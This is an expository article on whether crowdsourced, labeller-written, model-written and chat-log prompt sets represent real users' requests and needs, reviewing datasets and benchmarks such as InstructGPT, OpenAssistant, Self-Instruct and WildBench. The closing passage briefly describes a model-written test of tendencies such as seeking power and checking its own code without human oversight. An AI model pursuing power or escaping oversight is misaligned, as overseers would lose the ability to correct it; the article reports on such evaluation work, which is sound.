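# Do crowdsourced and model-written instruction datasets represent what users need?

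## What does it mean for a test prompt to represent users?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and a prompt is the text that a person or another program gives it to respond to. An instruction is a prompt that sets a task. Developers collect instructions into instruction datasets, often with answers attached, and use them to train or test models. A benchmark is a test that other people can rerun. It consists of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, which together stand in for some wider ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, gives GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning using grade-school word problems, and an answer counts only if it matches the key exactly.

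A wedding speech can't be graded by checking whether it exactly matches a reference answer, so many chat benchmarks use a model judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which works through a checklist of five to ten questions about each answer before scoring it from 1 to 10.

Some benchmark prompts are crowdsourced, meaning that a crowd of paid workers, employees or volunteers writes them on request without needing the answers themselves. Researchers write others, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues describe as based on author-written examples. Model-written, or synthetic, prompts are written by a language model, with or without human examples to start from. When Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked six models for maths problems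 in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, most of the problems told the student to compute something, a type the researchers illustrate with "Solve 3x + 5 = 20 for x."

The remaining source of test prompts is chat logs, which record conversations that people had with a chatbot for their own purposes. WildChat, the public log of about a million conversations behind WildBench, includes a request for Python code to search a folder and its subfolders and "delete images that are not horizontal". Real tasks like this are scarce in benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, while 43.3% included items that researchers wrote by hand and 31.2% included items from a language model.

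Strictly, only a set of prompts can represent users. A set is representative when its mix of requests roughly matches the usage distribution of a stated population of users. A usage distribution is the share of real use that falls to each kind of request. Researchers measure the difference between two such distributions with a divergence, a number that is zero when they are identical. But "kind of request" can refer to several properties, and a set can match users on one but not another.

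### Subject, wording, difficulty and conduct

When people ask whether a test prompt represents users, they usually have its subject and task in mind. Two requests can share a subject but differ in task, such as explaining a tax form and filling one in, and a model may be good at only one of them.

Test prompts can match users' requests in subject and task but still differ in wording. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 requests that programmers typed to coding assistants with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used test of bug-fixing and feature-writing. Of the real requests, 88% gave only the barest information, along the lines of "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. The other benchmark problems often included steps to reproduce the fault or a description of the computing environment. *RealSWE* infers that benchmarks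 probably overstate how well models handle real coding requests. This is plausible, but a count of what prompts contain cannot by itself establish how much the missing detail reduces a model's performance.

WildBench shows how a set can follow users in one respect and depart from them in another on purpose. Lin and colleagues had three models rate the difficulty of WildChat tasks and threw out every task that all three rated easy or very easy. From the rest they drew 1,500 at random, to keep the mix of task types close to the log's, and after a check by hand they kept 1,024. So the set aims to resemble its users in what they ask for, and is much harder than their ordinary traffic. (The draw came from a pool that had already lost its easy tasks. If easy tasks are commoner in some types than in others, the mix of types will have shifted too.)

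Representing users also means capturing what they do after the first answer. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story-writing in chat logs, found users who repeatedly returned to earlier prompts to continue them in new directions, whereas story benchmarks mostly use short, fixed prompts. Asking recruits to imitate this behavior leads to some odd instructions. According to *RealCompanion* (2026), workers for one collection of multi-session conversations are told to write as though days had passed. Replaying a log does not fully solve the problem either. WildBench supplies up to four earlier turns of a conversation, but these are fixed and the tested model writes only the next reply, so the test does not include the user's reaction to that reply.

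### Why the mix matters

The headline score of a benchmark is usually an average over its prompts. That makes it a weighted mean of the scores on each kind of request:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the model's average score on the first kind of request, w₁ is the share of prompts of that kind, and the shares add up to 1. A tester who gathers 500 prompts and takes the plain average has weighted each kind by how many of the 500 happened to be of that kind, even without choosing any weights.

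Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on advice, and model B scores 70 and 75. If 80% of the prompts are about coding, A gets 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76 and B gets 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 75 = 71. If only 20% are about coding, A falls to 64 and B rises to 74.

| Share of coding prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76 | 71 |
| 60% | 72 | 72 |
| 20% | 64 | 74 |

The models tie at 72 when coding makes up 60% of the mix, and the lead switches at that point even though neither model has changed. The ranking can reverse only if each model is better than the other at something. If A were better at both coding and advice, it would lead under any mix, and changing the mix would affect only the size of its lead.

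Real benchmarks do differ this much in how they weight tasks. Lin and colleagues count 6% coding tasks in AlpacaEval and over 57% coding and debugging in Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. A model can also lead in one field and trail in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with a record 170 in mathematics, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Both companies have since released newer models, but at the time a mathematician and a programmer had good reason to rank the two differently.

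It is tempting to conclude that a tester can repair an unrepresentative benchmark by reweighting it. That works only for part of the error. Write w and s for the shares and scores on the test, and w′ and s′ for the shares and scores on what users really send. The gap between the test score and the score users would see is then

Σws − Σw′s′ = Σ(w − w′)s + Σw′(s − s′)

The first sum comes from the wrong mix of prompts, and correct weights remove it. The second comes from prompts of the right kind that differ from users' prompts in wording, difficulty or conduct, and reweighting can't remove it. In the example, suppose A scores 80 on coding when bug reports are neatly written but would score only 70 on terse ones, while B scores 70 on both. If users write terse reports and 80% of their prompts are coding, A's true score is 68 and B wins with 71, even though the tester had the right mix.

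### Representativeness and coverage

Coverage differs from representativeness. A set has coverage if it includes every kind of request at least once, however common that kind is in real use. Fifty prompts for each of twenty kinds of request would give full coverage, but would represent users only if they made each kind equally often. A representative sample can still miss rare kinds of request. If one request in a thousand is of a particular kind, a random sample of 500 prompts has a 61% chance (0.999 to the power of 500) of containing none.

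A company choosing a model for its support desk wants a representative set, because the score should predict how the average customer will fare. Someone looking for dangerous failures wants coverage. A question about a drug overdose may be very rare and still matter more than a thousand recipe requests, but it barely affects a usage-weighted mean. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, make the same point about groups of people, arguing that a high average can hide severe failures for a minority. Developers often want both kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "challenging prompts" and another with forecasts of misbehaviour based on a simulation of the company's internal coding traffic.

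Some testers don't aim for a representative benchmark. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) deliberately leave government, real estate and insurance out of theirs. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make money from the most capable models, and they call it a mistake to build a general benchmark around each industry's share of the economy. This is a coherent choice for tracking the frontier, but an insurance office can learn little from the results.

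Problems arise when a score is reported without stating whom it is meant to describe. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes whether tasks cover a domain from whether scores support claims about deployment, and recommends that benchmark authors state the population they have in mind. Sampling practice suggests that many have not done this. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined space of tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Results on convenient datasets may not generalize. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result on its questions does not predict performance on larger numbers.

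### Requests are not needs

A prompt set that matched a chat log in every respect would represent people's requests but not necessarily their needs, because a log shows only what people thought to ask of a tool they already had. Someone who assumes that a chatbot cannot understand a scanned lease never sends one, so the log records no demand for reading leases. People also make new requests when chatbots improve. Lin and colleagues attribute the long prompts in WildChat to the ability of GPT-4-Turbo, one of the chatbots behind it, to take in very long texts. A log therefore goes out of date along with the model used to collect it.

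Even when people do ask, they tend to leave out part of what they want. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), which tests how well models interview users about software they want built, starts from the observation that people express needs incompletely, bit by bit or ambiguously. A model can therefore follow the request as written without meeting the need behind it. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) scored task success and needs separately, using simulated users with assigned personalities and needs. Of 4,594 conversations in which the model passed the task, 2,014 (43.8%) left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. The self-doubting persona had the highest average score for task success, 78.71, and the lowest for needs, 37.13. The figures show that the two scores can differ widely, but because the needs were assigned, they don't measure how often real people's needs go unmet.

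Finding out what people need takes evidence other than chat logs. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) draws on logs but acknowledges that they limit what it can say about motives, and it proposes design sessions with students to uncover needs the logs do not show. Mondal and Bhardwaj would measure usefulness by comparing what a person can do before and after using the system, which no collection of prompts can do alone. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) goes further, arguing that chatbots automate creative and intellectual work when people mostly want relief from drudgery. If that is right, chat logs are a poor place to look for needs. However, the surveys it cites mainly record worry about AI, which is weak evidence of what people would rather have.

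Another option is to start with tasks people already do at work. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met that standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index. The people who set these tasks needed the results, but they all belong to one research group.

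### Two meanings of "model preferences"

A common worry about model-written tests is that they reflect the preferences of models rather than users. "The preferences of models" can mean two things, and each affects a different part of a test.

A test prompt can represent what a model writes about when someone asks it to invent tasks. Tan and colleagues compared the problems their six models wrote with 1,477 from a published school curriculum. Computation made up 81% of the models' problems and about 49% of the human-written ones. Problems that require students to analyse someone's reasoning or to connect two representations each made up less than 1% of the models' problems. Prompting the models for variety reduced the share of computation only to 64%. The curriculum records what textbook authors set, so the comparison shows that the models wrote a narrower range of problems than those authors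 did, but it doesn't show what pupils would ask for.

Different models also tend to write about different subjects. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave sixteen models neutral openings such as "Actually," to continue. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models produced programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while the most frequent subject for Meta's Llama models was literature, at 9.1%. The result is only weak evidence about model-written prompts, because continuing a text without the usual chat formatting is quite different from writing a test on request.

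"Model preferences" can also mean which answers a model judge favours, and these preferences affect scores regardless of who wrote the questions. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 model judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. Agreement was lower (64.2%) on factual accuracy, where it is most desirable. Much of the disagreement over winners came from how judges weighted the qualities. For example, one gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another weighted empathy above correctness. Length is a familiar example of such a preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama 3.3-70B and two Gemini models favoured longer answers even when the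 extra length was filler, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones.

Work on AI welfare and safety also uses the phrase "revealed preferences", but for the preferences of models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let models choose which of two tasks to perform. This use of the phrase doesn't concern a benchmark's questions or scores.

A model can influence a test by writing the questions or by grading the answers, and a test may involve only one of these. For example, a model can write arithmetic problems that are graded with an answer key, while WildBench uses logged user prompts and has GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers. Either kind of influence can bias the ranking of models. Generator bias is the tendency of a model to do better, relative to others, on a test it wrote than on an independent one. Judge self-preference is the tendency of a model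 judge to rate its own answers above what their quality warrants. Both may extend to a whole model family, meaning models that share a developer or a base model, or that were trained on one another's outputs. Neither bias depends on whether the questions resemble what users ask, so a model could write a perfectly representative test and still have an advantage on it.

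## Who wrote the human-written instruction collections?

The first large instruction collections began as directions for people. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) built Natural Instructions in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. They asked the makers of nine text datasets, mostly sets of questions and answers, for the directions given to crowd workers, then split the longer directions into single tasks. The directions for QASC, a set of science questions, yielded six tasks, including writing a question, answering it and inventing a wrong answer. The collection has 61 tasks and 193,000 worked examples.

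These were genuine requests from researchers who needed the work done, but they needed it as material for training and testing language software. Eight of the 61 tasks call for incorrect answers, which are useful to few people other than someone assembling a multiple-choice test. Mishra and colleagues also edited the instructions to fix typos and ambiguities and cut repetition.

Other researchers started from finished datasets and added the instructions afterwards. Google's FLAN collection and PromptSource, a shared library of prompts, both work this way. A contributor might take a set of film reviews and write "Is this review positive?", and software attaches the question to every review. Super-NaturalInstructions, the successor to Natural Instructions, has more than 1,600 tasks. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, used part of it as a test and noted that most of its tasks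 came out of research and leaned towards classification (sorting texts under fixed labels). Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, call converted academic tasks "narrow and unrealistic".

### What OpenAI's customers asked for

OpenAI could check this early because it had customers using its models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Most of the prompts came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. The researchers removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 prompts per customer, so the heaviest users count for less than they did in real traffic. Contractors then sorted the prompts into ten use cases.

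| Use case | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Outline an essay about John von Neumann |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who Leonardo da Vinci is |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List ways to regain enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation with an AI assistant |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Turn a résumé into a short profile |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Explain a passage to a second grader |
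| Classification | 3.5% | Label the sentiment of a tweet |
| Other | 3.5% | Continue a line about a video game, repeated four times |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Use a supplied article to advise on buying a yoga mat |
| Extraction | 1.9% | Pull keywords from a text |

(The examples paraphrase ones that the researchers made up to resemble customers' prompts.)

Classification and the two kinds of question answering make up about 18% of the total, while generation and brainstorming make up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues think academic datasets favour classification and question answering because software can score the answers automatically.

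The table is a rough guide even to OpenAI's customers. Contractors wrote about a fifth of the prompts in the dataset behind it, although the researchers present it as a breakdown of customers' prompts. The customers were also an unusual group. For most of the project, people had to join a waitlist to use the models, and the list began with OpenAI employees. About 96% of the prompts were in English.

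To see whether the mix mattered, the researchers trained copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and on the PromptSource data used for the T0 model, with about a million examples from each. Contracted labellers then compared the models' answers to customers' prompts. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that public datasets do not reflect how people use their models.

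That comparison favours InstructGPT, which had learned from labellers' rankings of answers and from prompts like those in the test. The FLAN and T0 models had neither advantage. A closer match for them is the baseline model, which learned only by imitating answers that labellers had written. The models trained on the academic collections still did badly against this baseline. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons with it and the T0 model won 26.8%, while InstructGPT won 73.4%.

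But customers had supplied few of the baseline's 12,725 training prompts. Labellers had written 11,295 of them, or 89%. They wrote fewer distinct instructions than that, because the researchers made several prompts from one instruction by swapping its examples. A model trained mostly on crowdsourced prompts therefore served customers better than models trained on recast academic tasks. This is evidence against the academic tasks, but no reason to dismiss prompts by paid writers. It also doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the prompts and how much from the answers, because the baseline had learned from full answers in the labellers' own style, and labellers were the judges.

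### What the labellers wrote

OpenAI turned to labellers because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, which was poor at following them. Labellers wrote three kinds of prompt:

- **Plain:** any task the labeller could think of, as long as the tasks varied.
- **Few-shot:** an instruction together with several worked examples, such as tweets labelled by sentiment.
- **User-based:** a prompt to fit a use that someone had described when applying to join the waitlist.

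The user-based prompts drew indirectly on applicants' real plans. To protect applicants' privacy, one labeller first reduced the applications to vague task descriptions, and others then wrote prompts to fit them.

Labellers may leave sensitive subjects out of the prompts they write, perhaps because they are reluctant to invent an embarrassing or upsetting request for an employer. Only 0.9% of prompts were labelled as sensitive in a training set where labellers wrote 89% of them, compared with 6.9% in a set where customers wrote 80%. This is weak evidence, because the labels changed during the project and the researchers did not apply every label to every prompt.

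### Employees and volunteers

Later collections borrowed their prompt categories from InstructGPT. In 2023 the software company Databricks released Dolly, about 15,000 prompts and answers written by more than 5,000 of its employees, using categories taken largely from the InstructGPT paper. No Robots, which the AI company Hugging Face released the same year, has 10,000 prompts and answers by hired writers, and its mix of categories closely follows the table above. The proportions therefore came from OpenAI's early customers, whose prompts the writers had never seen. Such a collection can match only those customers' mix of categories, and the writers still choose the subjects within each category.

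People can easily lose track of where such prompts came from. Patel and colleagues made about 18 million prompt templates from what they describe as queries by real users. Their sources include chat logs and search queries, but also Dolly and FLAN.

The largest volunteer effort was OpenAssistant, a project of the German non-profit LAION. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that the project collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers. Some volunteers wrote opening prompts, while others played the assistant, continued a conversation as the user, or rated and ranked messages. They earned points and leaderboard places for this work. Inventing prompts was so popular that the organizers held a lottery to decide which ones would get answers. At release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were single prompts still waiting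 in the lottery, so someone who needed an answer would not have used the system.

Volunteers followed written guidelines that told them to "ask questions that reflect real-life situations and needs", vary their phrasing and politeness, and favour requests that call for lateral thinking or specialized knowledge. The guidelines ruled out typos, prompts without a clear request, near-repeats of a volunteer's earlier prompts, and anything the assistant would have to refuse.

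Each rule in the OpenAssistant guidelines makes sense for training data, but together they remove much of what real users do, such as making typos and asking the same thing twice. In InstructGPT's test set of customer prompts, labellers marked 7.9% as having unclear intent. A test made from prompts that follow the guidelines would show little about how a model handles such requests.

### A narrow set of authors

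Kilcher and colleagues surveyed OpenAssistant's contributors and got 270 replies, about one for every fifty volunteers. Of those who replied, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. They advertised the survey in the project's channel on Discord, a chat platform, so it mostly reached active members and may not represent the rest. However, active members matter disproportionately because a small group of them wrote a large share of the data.

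Publicity also shaped the collection, whose mix of languages mostly reflects who heard about it. English and Spanish dominate, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute the Spanish share to well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning who promoted the project.

Kilcher and colleagues expect the data to reflect the contributors' interests and values, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, repeats the warning. Neither source measures how different the prompts would have been with other writers. Kilcher and colleagues found 33 topics in the English messages, ranging from cooking and music to quantum physics, which suggests wide coverage but doesn't show that the mix is representative.

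Paid writers are not a cross-section of users either. OpenAI hired about 40 labellers, mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, and chose them partly for their skill at spotting sensitive content. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 14 were under 35 and 17 had a university degree. In *LaMDA* (2022), which describes an early chatbot, Google's researchers acknowledge that their crowd workers may not reflect the chatbot's users and that people aged 25 to 34 are over-represented.

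The collection with the narrowest authorship is a test set. Wang and colleagues wanted to measure how well models handle practical requests, which they felt Super-NaturalInstructions did not cover. Some of them brainstormed areas where a language model might be useful, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming, and wrote 252 "user-oriented" tasks, each with one example. One task is to write a ticket in Jira, a tool for tracking office work, about settling in a new employee. Others are to give the web code for a described colour, write a questionnaire for hotel guests, or put a formula in first-order logic into plain English.

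These tasks are closer to everyday use than inventing wrong answers to science questions. But they are "user-oriented" only in intent, since no users took part. They reflect what a few language researchers in 2022 imagined people would want. Even so, they stayed in use because AlpacaEval later included them.

Two of the authors also graded the models' answers, without knowing which model had written each one. They said ordinary crowd workers could not judge tasks such as the logic formula. Another advantage is that people grading their own tasks know what they meant, whereas Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labellers had to guess what a customer meant. Neither arrangement shows whether an answer would have helped someone who had the problem.

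Members of the same university group had also written the 175 seed tasks from which GPT-3 generated training data for the model under test. Wang and colleagues checked for overlap using ROUGE-L, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1. On average, a seed task's closest match scored 0.34 among the 252 tasks and 0.21 among the 119 from Super-NaturalInstructions. Similar writing habits may explain part of the gap, and so may the size of the larger set, which offers more chances of a close match.

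### When the crowd uses a model

Natural Instructions and InstructGPT's labeller-written prompts predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Since then, a crowd worker's prompt may have been written by a model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, looked for model-written work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid workers a dollar to summarize the abstract of a medical paper and collected 46 summaries from 44 people. A classifier, trained on ChatGPT's summaries and on human ones from before ChatGPT existed, labelled 21 of the 46 as machine-written, or 15 with a stricter threshold. The paper therefore estimates that 33–46% were machine-written. Keystroke records gave some support to this result, since the classifier with the stricter threshold labelled as human all five summaries that workers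 had typed without pasting anything.

The sample was tiny, but a larger study a month later found much the same. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and estimated that about a third used a model. They then tested ways to prevent this with 720 more workers. Use fell from 27.6% among workers who faced no restriction to 15.9% among those who were directly asked not to use a model and saw the text as an image, which they could not copy. Asking people to write "in your own words" made almost no difference.

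Owning up was rare. Of 31 workers whom near-certain signs gave away, such as an impossibly fast finish, only 11 admitted using a model. A dataset maker therefore can't establish human authorship by asking. OpenAssistant banned volunteers who posted ChatGPT's answers and deleted messages with telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues accept that some will have got through. (Another 8,576 messages in the collection are openly synthetic.)

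How far these figures apply to prompt writing is uncertain. Summarizing a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a model, so workers were unusually tempted to use one. Using a model saves less effort for someone who has to think up a single question, though it would save more for a worker who owes a requester fifty varied prompts. The estimates also date from mid-2023, and Veselovsky and colleagues expected them to go out of date as models and habits changed.

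If prompt writers do use models, their prompts are probably less varied. The summaries that the Prolific study classed as machine-written scored 45.6 on a measure of how alike texts are, against 27.1 for the human ones. But they were at least as good as the human summaries, keeping 40.1% of the key terms in the original compared with 31.2%, so a requester who checks only for quality would tend to accept them.

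### Why developers still ask people to write prompts

Customers' prompts are harder to share than volunteers' writing, partly because of consent. OpenAssistant's volunteers knew they were contributing to a public dataset, and the project could release it under a permissive licence. OpenAI took customer prompts from the Playground rather than from the products its customers had built, because it could notify Playground users that their prompts might train later models. It filtered personal details out of the training prompts, and the examples it published were made up. Wang and colleagues complain that because such data is private, outsiders can't easily learn what role it played in InstructGPT's success.

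Crowdsourcing also lets developers control coverage. They can commission prompts in a language or on a subject that their logs barely contain. They can choose the writers too. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, some dataset makers deliberately recruit from under-represented groups. This improves coverage but does not by itself make the dataset representative.

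Developers sometimes have no useful log of user prompts to draw on. OpenAI had none when it began work on InstructGPT, so it trained a model on prompts written by labellers. Customers then had a reason to start writing instructions of their own.

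## How does a model write an instruction dataset?

Writing prompts by hand takes time and money, so in 2022 researchers began using language models to write them. Wang and colleagues developed Self-Instruct, a method that researchers have adapted for many later datasets, and ran it on the original GPT-3. That model had not been trained to follow instructions, so they gave it a list of prompts to continue. Generating the whole dataset cost about $600.

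### The Self-Instruct procedure

Self-Instruct starts from 175 seed tasks, each with one worked example. The researchers and their labmates wrote these, aiming for varied and interesting uses of a language model.

For each call to GPT-3, a program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier by GPT-3. It numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the text with "Task 9:". The most likely continuation is another task, and GPT-3 can keep adding tasks until it reaches number 16.

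GPT-3 then labels each new instruction as classification or not, using 31 labelled examples from the seeds. The label determines how GPT-3 writes an example for the instruction. For most tasks it writes the input first and then the output, such as an unsorted list followed by the sorted one. This worked badly for classification because the inputs tended to fall under a single label. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any. So for classification tasks it writes the output first, such as the label "Unsatisfied", and then a matching input, such as a conversation in which a customer complains about a slow refund.

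Finally, the program filters the results. A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual form of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

"Write a poem about dogs" and "Write a poem about cats" share four of their five words, so they score 8/10 = 0.8 and the rule would reject the second. "Compose some verses on my puppy" shares no words with the first, so it scores 0 and would be accepted. The rule limits repeated wording but does little about repeated ideas. Other rules discard instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not handle, and examples whose output merely repeats the input.

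The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 random instructions, with one example for each. Of these, 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input, 58% had a correct output, and 54% met all three criteria. Faulty outputs matter less if a tester wants only the prompts, but they would make poor reference answers for grading.

No user takes part at any step. The seeds reflect what one research group found interesting, and the reviewer checked whether an instruction made sense, not whether anyone would want it carried out. The mix of tasks isn't based on user demand either. Tasks with a small set of possible answers, which Wang and colleagues count as classification, made up 14% of the seeds and 22% of the generated instructions. Classification was much rarer among prompts from OpenAI's customers, though OpenAI's contractors may have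 defined it more narrowly.

### Rewriting, reversing and role-playing

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) kept the 175 seeds but replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model that could follow instructions. This let them state their requirements directly and ask for twenty tasks at a time. They also stopped treating classification tasks separately. They generated 52,000 instructions for under $500 and used them to train a small model, also called Alpaca. In a blind comparison on the Self-Instruct team's 252 test tasks, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The seeds and the test came from the same research group, so the result is weak evidence of how Alpaca would do with the public.

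Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), takes existing prompts and has ChatGPT make them harder. Each round applies one of six rewriting instructions at random. Five of them deepen the prompt:

- add a constraint
- widen or deepen the question
- replace general terms with specific ones
- require more steps of reasoning
- add complicated input, such as a table or code

The sixth asks for a new, "even more rare" prompt in the same field. Four rounds starting from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions produced 250,000.

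A deepening step may add up to 20 words, so four rounds can add 80 words of conditions to a short request. The programmers in *RealSWE* usually left details out instead. But prompts that few people would send can still be good training material. *WizardLM* compared a model trained on 70,000 evolved prompts with one trained on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Human judges gave the model trained on evolved prompts a win rate 12.4 points higher on a test that the *WizardLM* team built to include more hard prompts, and 3.8 points higher on an older test.

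Instruction backtranslation treats a piece of web text as an answer and generates a prompt for it. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 3,200 examples from OpenAssistant to produce a prompt when given an answer. They ran it on 502,000 passages from web pages. A second model, trained on the same examples in the normal order, rated each pair out of five, and the strictest selection kept 41,821 pairs. Because people wrote the answers, the prompts cover subjects that people write about. However, the method can produce only requests whose answers someone has already published, which excludes a particular applicant's question "Why was my visa application refused?"

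*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates prompts without seeds or documents. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with one marker that opens the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. Xu, Jiang and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3-Instruct models only the user's marker, and the models continued the text by writing a user's message. Repeating this produced 4 million prompts.

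More than half of the prompts in the Magpie set from the larger Llama model seek information, and creative writing is the next most common category. Xu and colleagues consider this mix consistent with what people ask for in practice, but they cite AlpacaEval, which is a benchmark and not a record of use. OpenAI's early customers asked for generated text about three times as often as they asked questions. The categories and populations differ, so this doesn't prove the Magpie mix wrong, but it shows that the claimed match with real use needs evidence.

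Persona-based prompting asks a model to write as a particular kind of person, such as a night-shift nurse or a chess coach. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a billion such descriptions derived from web text. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes Nemotron-Personas, which instead follows census and administrative statistics, so that traits such as age and region occur about as often as in the real population. The Japanese company NTT DATA used these personas to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000 for training, and its model's accuracy on questions rose from 15.3% to 79.3%.

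Census data determines the personas' demographics, but a model still has to guess what a 58-year-old baker would type to a chatbot. A country's residents also differ from its chatbot users. Personas don't guarantee varied wording either. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that persona-derived prompts used a less varied vocabulary than human-written ones on every measure. Adding fine detail to the personas made no noticeable difference.

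### Starting from real prompts

A model can also start from real prompts. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) pooled 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets, including WildChat and OpenAssistant. They describe all seven as human-labelled but also say that one, UltraChat, is synthetic. They discarded incomplete and non-English conversations, grouped prompts with similar meanings and kept one from each group, which left 690,000 prompts. Llama-3-70B then scored these on seven criteria, including specificity and technical accuracy. Only the 29,000 prompts that met all seven criteria were used as seeds.

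The method, attributed grounding, gives each seed request a background. A web search finds a related document, and the model makes up a user and a motive that would explain the request. A smaller model then follows these examples in reverse, starting from a web page, making up a user and a motive, and writing the request. It generated a researcher developing a diagnostic tool, who asks how to design a test that detects several mutations at once, from a medical abstract about thyroid samples. Zhu and colleagues produced a million prompts this way and called the set SynthQuestions.

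The seeds come largely from real users, but keeping only one prompt from each group of similar prompts removes information about how common each request was. A request that thousands of people made counts the same as a request that one person made. The web pages then determine the mix of subjects. A page about thyroid samples produces a user interested in thyroid samples, even if few of a chatbot's users are.

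FineInstructions keeps more of the users' own wording. Patel and colleagues had a model replace the specific parts of each collected query with labelled blanks, giving templates such as "Give me free apps that convert a file from [format #1] to [format #2]". Another model matched templates to web documents that could fill the blanks and supply an answer. A third filled in the blanks and produced an answer, at least 80% of which had to be copied from the document. A model judge then discarded instruction-answer pairs that it scored below 4 out of 5. The dataset has about 1.08 billion instructions made from 4.3 million templates, and no template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions.

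The mix of sources in the final instructions differs from the mix in the collected queries. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 10.6 million of the roughly 21.5 million queries, but its templates account for at most 1% of the final instructions. GooAQ, a set of search-engine questions, supplied 3 million queries, and its templates account for about half. Another 27% came from Reddit, and only about 15% from the chat logs LMSYS-Chat and WildChat. The matching step probably caused much of this shift, since a simple question fits many web pages and a complicated one fits few. Patel and colleagues weighted the choice of templates to match the complexity of queries in chat data, but they made no such correction for subjects or tasks.

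### Models as test writers

The methods so far mostly produce training data, but models also write tests. In 2022 Perez and colleagues published a set of model-written evaluations that includes Anthropic's Advanced AI Risk dataset. The dataset has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 tendencies, such as seeking wealth or power. One question is whether the model being tested expects to check its own code someday without human oversight, and a "yes" counts as power-seeking. People wrote about a third of the questions. Models wrote the rest from a description of the tendency and a few examples, and crowd workers checked some of the model-written questions.

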